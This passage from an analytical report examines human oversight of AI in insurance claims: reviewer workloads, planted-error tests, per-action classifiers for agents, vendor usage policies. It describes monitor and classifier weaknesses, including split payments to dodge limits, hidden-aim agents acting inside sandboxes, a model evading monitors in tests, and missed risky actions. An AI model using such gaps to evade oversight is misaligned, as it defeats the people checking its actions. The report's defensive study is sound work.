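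Quotas also put reviewers who disagree with B at a disadvantage. If overruling B requires a ten-minute written explanation, a reviewer who finds all eight mistakes in a batch of 400 claims spends 80 minutes on them and has 43 seconds for each remaining claim, while a colleague who approves everything finishes early. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

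The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research in which people skipped checks more often under a heavy mental load. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave in to wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure. Reviewers may also speed up without a quota. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut average reading time from 21 seconds to 13, and the share of cancers found fell by 7%.

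### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *AI and Human Oversight* quotes his main argument. He was writing about public agencies, but his reasoning also applies to an insurer that defends B by pointing to its handlers.

Green starts from the premise that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". The experiments above support a weaker version. In Chanda and colleagues' study, for example, physicians who were right at first kept their answer in 65% of the cases where the model was wrong. How well people oversee a model also depends on the task, the feedback and the staffing, and Green's premise is strongest for a reviewer with 54 seconds per claim.

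The next step in the argument is that a rule requiring oversight legitimises a faulty system, because an agency can adopt the system and answer its critics by saying that a person is in charge, even though the faults remain. A defender of the rule could reply that, without it, the agency might run the same system with no reviewer. A demanding rule can also deter bad deployments, since an insurer that must pay for 100 hours of review a day may decide that B isn't worth it. But this defence works only if the rule requires real review, because a signature costs almost nothing. The European Commission's draft guidelines remove one incentive for token review, because under them human approval doesn't lower a system's legal class.

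When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the insurer can blame the handler who signed it, although someone else chose B, set the quota and decided what the handler could see. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. One answer is to make whoever sets the staffing and targets responsible for the review's error rate. The handler would remain responsible for carelessness, but not for errors caused by having only 54 seconds for a review that takes three minutes.

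Green concludes that institutional oversight should replace human oversight as the main safeguard, so that the institution has to justify using the system at all. The people who make that decision for the institution make it once, with time to examine results from thousands of cases, whereas a handler decides hundreds of times a day with one file at a time. They may still be under pressure to approve a system that their employer has already bought. Green's argument is convincing against untested review but much weaker when the share of errors that reviewers catch has been measured, which is the kind of evidence an institution would need for its own decision.

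### Measuring review with planted errors

Srivastava proposes counting human review as a safeguard only after reviewers have been tested with planted errors at a realistic workload. The test measures how many errors reviewers detect, how often they wrongly intervene, how quickly they escalate problems and whether they have the authority to act. If a reviewer cannot block or reverse an action, the safeguard fails however alert the reviewer is. For a high-consequence deployment, the team that runs the system can't rely on its own measurements. The same test could apply to people who approve an agent's actions.

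For B, the insurer could secretly insert four wrong refusals a day into the normal queue for 15 working days. A second system would have to intercept any that a handler approved, so that no customer received a false refusal. If handlers caught 48 of the 60, the measured catch rate would be 80%, but the insurer could be 95% confident only that the true rate was at least about 70%. With 40 real mistakes a day, it should plan for up to 12 a day getting through.

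The test also needs to measure how many correct recommendations handlers overturn, because a handler who rejected every recommendation would catch all 60 planted errors but be useless as a reviewer.

The result could look too good if the insurer put all 60 errors into one day's work, because handlers would meet mistakes far more often than usual and might become more alert. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read a test set with many added cancers and found a much higher share of them than the original readers had in ordinary screening. Adding four errors to 2,000 claims would raise B's error rate only from 2% to 2.2%.

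The planted errors must also be as persuasive as real ones. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians were right at first, they would have scored 92% on a test using only wrong answers with no apparent support, and 35% on one using only wrong answers with apparent support. The insurer should copy mistakes that B has made, including omissions, and report the results for each kind of mistake separately.

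Reviewers' behaviour can change after the test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their earlier practice. The insurer would therefore need to repeat the test, using new errors each time so that handlers could not score well by recognising old ones instead of reading the files.

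Srivastava acknowledges that planting errors is costly and that people can game it. The physician trials show that the basic technique works in an experiment, but the physicians either had 75 minutes for six cases or knew they were in a study. An insurer would have to test what handlers do during ordinary work, with several hundred claims in the queue.

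## Agents: classifying each action

To settle a claim, deployment D reads the file, looks up the policy, saves a note and sends the payment. Only the payment is hard to undo, but a single tier covers all four actions. If the insurer sets D's oversight to suit the payment, a person must approve every file D opens, while oversight suited to reading files lets payments go out unchecked.

Approving every action would also take a lot of staff time. Suppose D takes eight actions per claim. At 600 claims a day, staff would have to approve 4,800 actions, which would take 20 hours at 15 seconds each.

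The alternative is to classify each action just before it happens. The agent proposes an action, and a fixed rule or a classifier (a model that sorts actions) grades it. The action then runs, waits for a person's approval or is blocked. The grade depends mainly on whether someone could reverse the action, how many people or records it would affect, and whether someone with authority has permitted it. For example, D might have permission to pay up to $1,000 without asking.

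| Action D proposes | Reversibility | Reach | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim file | Changes nothing | One claim | Part of D's job | Runs |
| Pay $640 | Hard to reverse | One customer | Within the limit | Runs |
| Pay $4,200 | Hard to reverse | One customer | Above the limit | Waits |
| Change bank details because a letter asks for it | Easy to reverse until the next payment | One customer | None | Waits |
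| Delete the payment log | Irreversible | Every later audit | Forbidden | Blocked |

The $640 payment goes ahead because the insurer has authorised such payments in advance. That permission is justified only if the tests and monitoring behind it are sound, so D still needs a deployment tier. The change of bank details waits because anybody could have written the letter, even though a clerk could change the details back.

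Reading can also cause harm. If D opened 10,000 customers' medical files, it would change nothing in the insurer's records but could seriously breach the customers' privacy.

### How coding agents sort actions

Makers of coding agents have published the most detail on classifying actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes by default. Since August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which software makes most of these decisions.

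Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an agent's actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, run immediately. Edits to files inside the user's project also run, because the user can review them later. Most other actions, including web requests and operating system commands, go to a classifier.

The classifier compares the action with more than 20 block rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. It interprets permission narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code) does not authorise the agent to delete branches that colleagues share. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The system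 brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews only Codex's requests to go outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so users were asked three questions instead of 720.

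### Which actions need confirmation

OpenAI and Google also publish rules for agents that operate a browser or desktop. These rules are closer to D's work because they cover payments and messages. OpenAI divides sensitive actions into those a person must take over, those the agent must confirm just before acting, and those the user can authorise in the original request. Google's tool labels each proposed action as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked. It has seven policy categories, some of which developers can switch off. Google also provides sample instructions that developers can give the agent.

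| Action | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Making a payment | Confirm immediately before | Confirm or block |
| Sending a message | Confirm immediately before | Agent may not send it on its own |
| Logging in to a site | Original request can authorise it | Confirm, in the sample instructions |
| Solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out robots | Confirm immediately before | Never solve it; ask the user, in the sample instructions |
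| Final step of changing a password | Person takes over | No specific rule |

Google and OpenAI both want the agent to finish the safe preparation before it asks for approval. In Google's example, an agent enters the recipient and the amount and stops before pressing "Send", so the user approves the exact payment. OpenAI makes an exception for private data. Typing it into a form already counts as sending it, so the agent must ask before typing.

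These rules suit an assistant working for one person at a screen. They would stop D 600 times a day for confirmation. The insurer can reasonably replace those confirmations with advance permission for small payments, but it then needs other evidence that the payments are correct, such as tests and sample checks.

It should also enforce the limit in the payment system itself. OpenAI advises developers to apply confirmation rules in their own software, because instructions to the model are not enough. It also warns that one script can perform many actions. For example, a supervisor could approve a script without noticing that it makes 40 payments.

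### Autonomy and the user's role

The same payment is riskier if nobody reviews it first, so the grade should also account for autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The right-hand column applies them to D.

| User's role | What the user does | A version of D |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and asks for help | A handler settles the claim and asks D to find a clause |
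| Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over | The handler checks the bills while D checks the policy |
| Consultant | Gives advice when the agent asks | D does the work but asks how to treat an unclear bill |
| Approver | Resolves problems and signs off important actions | D prepares a payment and the handler approves it |
| Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch | D pays, and a supervisor can only shut it down |

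D does not fit in one row because its user is an approver for payments above the limit and close to an observer for those below it. The insurer should therefore record a role for each kind of action, as well as one for the whole deployment.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, and can let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. So a better model doesn't oblige the insurer to give D more freedom. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions an agent's tools allow. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised and do little damage.

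However, their proposed autonomy test blurs the distinction. Testers would run an agent without help, then add help until it reached a set success rate, and assign an autonomy level based on how much help it needed. A weak agent that never asked permission would need a lot of help to succeed, so it could get a low level even though nobody would supervise it in real use. To set oversight, the insurer needs to know what D can do before a person steps in, whether or not D does it well.

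Approval can also be a weak constraint. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Developers choose an agent's starting level of autonomy, but users can change it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much autonomy people give agents. One part used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) made by other companies' software through Anthropic's public interface. Claude, Anthropic's model, scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The other part followed whole sessions in Claude Code.

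| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool calls from agents with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% |
| Tool calls with apparent human involvement | 73% |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |
| Human involvement, minimal-complexity tasks | 87% of tool calls |
| Human involvement, high-complexity tasks | 67% of tool calls |
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% among newer users, over 40% by 750 sessions |
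| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% among new users, about 9% among experienced ones |

Most actions were low-risk, and nearly half were software engineering. Anthropic grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Planting hidden code to steal access keys was among the highest-risk groups, at 6.0 and 8.0, although Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests.

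Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, whereas most tiering schemes would require it to rise. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and because experienced users may do more of the complex work.

Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to watching for trouble. It argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. That is plausible for software, which people can test before releasing it, but less convincing for D, because a supervisor who interrupts after a payment may be too late. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users stopped the dangerous actions, and experienced users may have been doing harder tasks.

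#### Calls judged in isolation

The study's main limitation is that Anthropic could not link calls through the public interface into sessions. Claude had the context of each call, such as the instructions and earlier conversation, but the researchers could not reconstruct how separate actions combined over time. The 0.8% figure is therefore a share of calls, and is weak evidence of how many sessions contained an irreversible action. If a session had 100 calls and each independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call would be 55%. Real calls are not independent, so the true share of sessions could be much higher or lower.

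Long coding jobs also contribute many calls each, so they count for more than a deployment like D, which finishes its work in a few steps. Claude often detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. But a customer may have had people checking results in ways Anthropic couldn't observe. Some actions may have been simulated.

The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became a default. The approval rates may have changed a lot since then.

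### Approval fatigue

A person who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading them. Anthropic reported in its first account of auto mode that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users rejected 3% of these prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

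Most commands are probably safe, so testing people with dangerous ones gives better evidence of inattention than counting approvals. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

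The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. They also knew they were in a study, which could have made them more careful. Even so, the results are evidence against adding routine human approval on top of a classifier. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Too many prompts can also lead users to remove the checks. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program.

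The insurer could ask its supervisors to review only the actions that most need their judgment. If D paused only for payments that were unusual or above the limit, and there were 30 of these a day, a supervisor could spend five minutes on each and finish in two and a half hours, compared with the 20 hours needed to approve all 4,800 actions at 15 seconds each. OpenAI similarly suggests combining several well-defined risky actions into one confirmation, as long as the confirmation leaves out steps that are still unclear.

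### How often the classifiers are wrong

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their automated reviewers. Google's documentation for its computer-use tool gives none.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's permission | 17% |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| | 1,053 commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
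| | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% |
| | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |

Each test used different actions, so the rates cannot be ranked against each other. The 17% comes from an early version and a small sample, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but it is still informative because the actions came from real work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. D could make the same mistake by treating a handler's message, "please sort this claim out", as permission to pay above the limit.

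Deliberately ambiguous cases are even harder to classify. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in a test with 128 such scenarios. Many of the missed actions got past the classifier as file edits.

Fewer misses usually mean more false alarms. The quick first stage of auto mode's classifier, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. Together they blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones. If those rates held for D's 4,800 daily actions, the quick stage would wrongly block about 400 a day and the full system about 19. The insurer could use the quick stage alone for just the 600 payments, where it would produce about 51 false alarms.

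When a whole system tests well, its classifier may have contributed little. Anthropic commissioned a test in which outsiders tried to hijack its agents through planted instructions, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all of them without the checks. In an OpenAI test of computer use, reported by the vendor blog Tenten, Auto-review cut unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% with the newer GPT-6 Astra.

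Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that a person check high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Low-risk actions that add up

Grading actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from their combination. D could get around its limit by splitting a $4,800 claim into six payments of $800, each within the limit. A model in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank did something similar when it sent $1,000 twice.

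| Sequence | How each action looks | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| D pays one large claim in six parts | A payment within the limit | A total for each claim |
| D changes a customer's bank details, then pays her valid claim to a fraudster | A correction, then a routine payment | A hold on payments after a change of details |
| D pays 40 false claims into one account | A small claim from a different customer | A total for each account |
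| A fault makes D pay every claim twice | A normal payment | A total for each day |

Existing tools deal with part of this problem. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier assesses what the program would do. It also checks the instructions one agent gives another when handing over work. Otherwise, the second agent would receive those instructions as though they came from the user, and everything would look authorised.

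Auto-review has a larger gap because it examines only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden aims could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox without any review. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, describes one safeguard based on multiple actions, which interrupts the agent after three rejections in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. This helps against an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, but it isn't triggered if every step is approved.

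Monitoring whole sessions can reveal more than classifying each action separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors full sequences of actions, along with the model's written reasoning, when its own staff use Astra. It has added a similar system for customers, which runs whenever the model uses tools. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors in tests, the model sometimes succeeded.

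For D, the insurer should check the sequence just before each payment, while it can still prevent the harm. The payment system could add up what D has already paid on that claim, to that account and on that day, and check whether the bank details changed recently. These fixed rules need no judgment about D's intentions, but they would delay payments to some honest customers who had just changed banks. If 2% of payments had to wait and each took five minutes to check, the insurer would need one hour of staff time a day.

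## How AI companies classify uses of their models

If D runs on another company's model, the insurer shares decisions about D's oversight with that company. AI companies publish usage policies that ban some uses of their models and attach conditions, such as human review, to others. These policies classify what customers do with a model, unlike capability thresholds, which classify what the model could do. A customer that breaks the policy can lose access to the model.

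Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, describes its high-risk uses in more detail than OpenAI's equivalent. It binds businesses that build products on Claude, including those that access it through a cloud provider, and the people who use those products. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most changes clarify existing rules, with new examples for the longer, more independent work Claude now does.

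### Bans and triggers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* starts with bans that apply to everyone, two of which limit what the insurer could build. The insurer could not use Claude to detect angry customers, because Anthropic bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban applies equally to a caller's voice and a typed message, which EU law treats differently. The insurer also could not add a rating of each claimant's trustworthiness to A's summaries without the claimant's knowledge or consent.

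A permitted use becomes high-risk if Claude provides a recommendation about a person in any of 11 areas. This is one of two ways a use can qualify as high-risk.

| Area | A recommendation that counts |
|---|---|
| Legal | What someone should do in a particular dispute |
| Medical | Whether to change a patient's dose |
| Finance | Which funds a person should buy |
| Credit | How much to lend an applicant |
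| Insurance | Whether to pay a claim |
| Housing | Which applicant should get a flat |
| Employment | Which candidates to reject |
| Education and credentials | Whether to expel a student |
| Healthcare access | Where to place a patient on a waiting list |
| Public benefits and services | Whether someone qualifies for a benefit |
| Legal status and adjudication | Whether to grant asylum |

This rule classifies uses by a list, so the customer does not rate how much harm an error could do. For example, a recommendation to refuse a claim for reading glasses is in the same class as one to refuse a claim for chemotherapy.

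The other trigger is physical. It applies when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and can do at least one of the following:

- move through a space where people may be present
- apply enough force to injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body, for example by adjusting the dose of a drug
- control safety systems, such as fire alarms and emergency shut-offs
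- run industrial processes in which a fault could hurt workers or the public

For hardware, Anthropic does ask customers to consider consequence by working out what could go wrong, how many people it could affect and how much control they keep.

Human approval works differently in each trigger. A robot arm falls outside the high-risk class if a technician approves its every movement. B stays in the class even if a handler approves every refusal it recommends, because that approval is how the insurer meets the requirements. The hardware rule therefore depends more on how carefully the person checks before approving. A technician who approves movements without looking could take the arm out of the class, and it would then not need the safety limits that Anthropic requires of high-risk equipment.

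### What the customer must do

A qualified person must "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before it reaches someone as advice or becomes a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. They must have the authority to change the recommendation, and they remain responsible for the result. A claims handler who can check whether a premium arrived on time may not be qualified to review B's conclusion that a cancer drug was medically unnecessary, so the insurer would need someone with medical training to review those refusals.

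Anthropic sets no minimum time for a review and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Five reviewers with 54 seconds for each claim would probably not be reviewing meaningfully, but the insurer cannot tell from the policy whether two minutes would be enough.

The customer must also clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or is the subject of the decision, that AI helped to produce it. The customer doesn't have to name Claude. A separate rule requires chatbots and agents that communicate with the public to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface, even if they only give out opening hours.

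High-risk equipment needs a qualified person who can watch and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce any safety limits, such as those on speed, force, temperature or dose.

Suppose a hospital uses Claude to steer a delivery robot along its corridors at no more than 3 km/h. A motor controller that cannot exceed 3 km/h would satisfy the policy. An instruction in the prompt would not be enough, because the model could misread it or follow a contrary instruction that someone had planted. The policy has no equivalent requirement for money, so D's payment limit could exist only in its prompt without breaking this rule, although it would be as easy to get around as a speed limit in the prompt.

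### Exclusions and favourable decisions

Many uses related to the 11 areas are exempt from the requirements because they do not provide the recommendation itself. Hardware that can't do serious harm is also exempt. The left column below follows Anthropic's exclusions, and the right column shows how a small change could put each use in the high-risk class.

| Outside the requirements | Probably inside them |
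|---|---|
| Explaining how a diabetes drug works | Telling a patient to take less of it |
| Explaining a diagnosis that a doctor has already given | Suggesting a different diagnosis |
| Summarising a file for internal use | Recommending what to decide |
| Carrying out a decision that a person has made | Making the decision |
| Running a household device whose worst failure is discomfort | Running a heater that could burn someone |
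| Reporting the pressure in a factory boiler | Adjusting the pressure without approval |

Applying a fixed rule or formula is also excluded if the model makes no judgment about the individual. D would be excluded if it looked up the standard payment for an X-ray in a price list, but not if it decided whether the patient had needed the X-ray.

Some favourable decisions are high-risk but need no human review. Where the law allows it, a customer may act on Claude's recommendation without review to pay an insurance claim, approve cover for care that a clinician has ordered, grant access to a healthcare service, or grant or continue a public benefit. The decision must be wholly favourable, so a partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions still needs a reviewer. The exemption removes only the review, so the customer would still have to disclose the use of AI.

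The exemption does not cover loans, tenancies or jobs. Anthropic does not explain why, but a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it, and offering a job to one applicant usually means rejecting another.

### The insurer's deployments under the policy

| Deployment | Class | What the insurer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A: summaries | Outside the requirements, as internal summarisation | Nothing extra, provided that A recommends no outcome |
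| B: refusal advice | High-risk | Have a qualified person review each recommendation, and tell the customer about the AI |
| C: telephone answers | High-risk when it decides whether a caller has cover | Disclose the AI on every call, and have a person review individual refusals |
| D: payments | High-risk, but exempt from review when it pays in full | Have a person review reduced payments, and tell customers about the AI |

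Anthropic's policy is stricter than EU law for B. The insurer's contract with Anthropic would require a handler to review B's advice, but the AI Act would not, since a private health insurer's claims management is not high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

A gets the lightest oversight, even though handlers sometimes read its summary instead of the file. The exclusion depends on whether A's output is the final recommendation, not on how much it influences the handler. If A leaves out a doctor's letter and the handler refuses the claim, the customer loses her treatment even though the insurer followed the high-risk rules.

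C is the hardest to classify. A caller who asks about the physiotherapy terms in her policy wants general information, but if she asks whether the insurer will pay for her physiotherapy next week, C has to make a coverage decision about her. A qualified person would have to review a "no" before she heard it, which is impossible in the middle of a live answer. C could give a "yes" without review if a clinician had ordered the treatment. The insurer could therefore let C confirm cover in those cases and transfer other callers to staff, but a mistaken "yes" would leave the caller with a bill unless the insurer honoured it.

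Most of D's work is exempt, but the text does not settle whether payments with deductions are. Suppose a customer claims $700 and D subtracts the $60 that her policy requires her to pay herself. The reduced payment is not wholly favourable to her. D also applied a fixed rule, which is excluded, but only after judging that the claim was valid. If 150 of D's 600 daily payments included a deduction and each took three minutes to review, the cautious reading, that they are not exempt, would require seven and a half hours of staff time a day.

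The exemption for paying claims has no upper limit either, so it covers a $60,000 payment as well as a $640 one. Anthropic designed the high-risk requirements to protect individuals, and a mistaken payment mainly hurts the insurer. The insurer still needs its own tier for D, based partly on how much money it could lose.

### How the high-risk list has changed

Anthropic introduced its high-risk category in 2024. The insurance entry covered integrations related to "underwriting, claims processing, or coverage decisions", as quoted by Marble and Dawson in *Evolving Generative AI Usage Policies Create New Uncertainties for Insurers*. This wording would probably have included A, because summarising a claim file is part of processing a claim. Marble and Dawson warned that the policy added requirements beyond existing US regulation. They wrote for Armilla AI, which assesses AI systems and offers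 insurance for them.

A year later, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements to outputs that consumers see, excluding dealings between businesses. *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes the wording that applied before the latest change. Under that wording, a qualified professional had to review advice and subjective decisions that directly affected individuals. Customers also had to disclose the AI if they presented its outputs directly to individuals.

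That left room for argument about B. Its recommendation goes to a handler, who writes the letter, so the insurer could have said that no customer saw the model's output. The 2026 policy removes this argument, because anyone subject to a decision based on a high-risk recommendation must be told that AI was involved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports that Anthropic regards the high-risk duties as unchanged, but the disclosure duty is at least much harder to dispute for a firm with a tool like B. Cornelißen also points out that a firm's customers and lawyers can now hold the firm to the explicit wording.

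The list also became more specific. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the two versions and finds that 11 areas replaced seven broad categories. The list no longer includes automatically generated content for publication, which used to require human review. If the insurer published AI-written articles about diet that gave no individual advice, Anthropic's high-risk rules would not require anyone to check them.

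### Microsoft's internal reviews

Microsoft classifies the AI products it develops and the custom systems it builds for customers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a recent rewrite of the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. The new Standard has separate requirements for models, platforms for building AI systems, and finished applications. For the first time, it also has a chapter on how Microsoft should deploy other companies' AI.

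Each of these layers has core requirements, which always apply. Scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as agents, the most capable models, and systems that hold personal or emotional conversations. A tool that summarises meetings might need to meet only the core requirements, while an agent that also emails the summary would have to meet the agent requirements as well. When a new kind of system appears, Microsoft can add a scenario without rewriting the rest of the Standard.

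Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software uses the answers to select the requirements. This should produce more consistent results than asking each team to rate its own product's risk, since people are more likely to agree on whether a tool can send email than on whether it is dangerous. The method also depends on asking the right questions. Microsoft has added quality checks on the results.

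Some products also need a Sensitive Use review, in which Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI advises the product team. A review is due when a product's foreseeable use or misuse could:

- seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine people's human rights

Microsoft's criteria describe harms, whereas Anthropic's 11 areas describe uses. If Microsoft built B for the insurer, it would probably meet the first criterion, because a refusal can keep a patient from treatment. Microsoft's approach can cover a dangerous use that nobody thought to list, but it leaves more to the reviewers' judgment.

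From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft conducted more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in that year. More than 30% of the year's Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similar systems, although a summary page in the source document applies the 30% figure to the nearly 2,500 releases instead.

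Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Use cases, or roughly 130, were custom systems for customers. About 27 of those were in healthcare and life sciences and 13 in financial services. The figures measure the reviewers' workload, not how often a review changed a product or stopped its release.

#### Copilot Cowork, from trigger to release

Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other office work in Microsoft 365, the company's business software. According to Microsoft's case study, Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. Agentic capability is not one of the three criteria, so in practice a system's capabilities may trigger a review before anyone has identified a particular harm.

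The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's red team identified three main groups of risks. Users or planted instructions could get around the safeguards, Cowork could produce harmful content, and it could make mistakes or wander from its task. The product team then wrote tests for these risks.

It also requires Cowork to get explicit approval before sending or changing content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Cowork can access only the data and functions the user can already access. It refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance, warns the user when it detects a possible planted instruction, and labels its output as AI-assisted.

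OpenAI's rules require agents that operate a computer to get confirmation immediately before sending a message. Cowork is more permissive because of the exception for original instructions. If a user asks it to email the minutes to her team, it may send them without showing her the final text.

Microsoft released Cowork to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. This gave the team about three months to look for problems while fewer people used the agent. Microsoft also published a guide to Cowork's intended uses and limitations.

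The case study describes the order of the work clearly but gives little evidence for the release decision. It reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the identified risks, but it doesn't give a failure rate, the number of tests or the threshold Cowork had to meet. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Cowork could have failed the review, or how close it came to failing.

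Copilot Health, which answers questions using a person's health records and data from devices such as fitness trackers, also had a Sensitive Use review. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians evaluated it. It asks follow-up questions because patients leave out important facts. Someone with calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long flight, which could make a blood clot more likely. Microsoft relied mainly on testing the product before release. If another company built a similar service on Claude that interpreted a user's symptoms to suggest a diagnosis, Anthropic's policy would require a qualified person to review each answer.

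### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in sensitive areas, including insurance, medical care, employment, housing, credit and migration. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI also bans tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

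The table sets these rules beside Anthropic's and Microsoft's. Google's row covers only its tool for agents that operate a browser or desktop.

| Company | What triggers extra oversight | Who provides it | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A recommendation in one of 11 areas, or one of six kinds of physical action without approval | The customer's qualified reviewer or operator | Monitoring, then warnings, limits or loss of access |
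| OpenAI | Automating a high-stakes action, or giving advice that requires a licence | The customer's reviewer or licensed professional | Monitoring, then loss of access or other penalties |
| Microsoft, for its own products | A Sensitive Use criterion, or agentic capability in Cowork's case | The product team and the Office of Responsible AI | Review before release, then monitoring |
| Google, for computer use | A proposed action that needs confirmation | The user | The tool labels the action; developers can switch off some categories |

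The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new version refers to "actions" and explicitly includes transactions, which makes it more relevant to D. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it has no exemption for favourable outcomes. D could therefore pay a $640 claim in full without review under Anthropic's policy, but doing so might break OpenAI's if $640 matters enough to the customer. OpenAI also does not specify when the review must happen, so it is unclear whether a handler could check D's payments the next morning. If the insurer changed suppliers, it would have to classify D again.

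OpenAI and Anthropic can both make exceptions. OpenAI may approve otherwise prohibited uses for specific partners after considering the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

### What the provider can see

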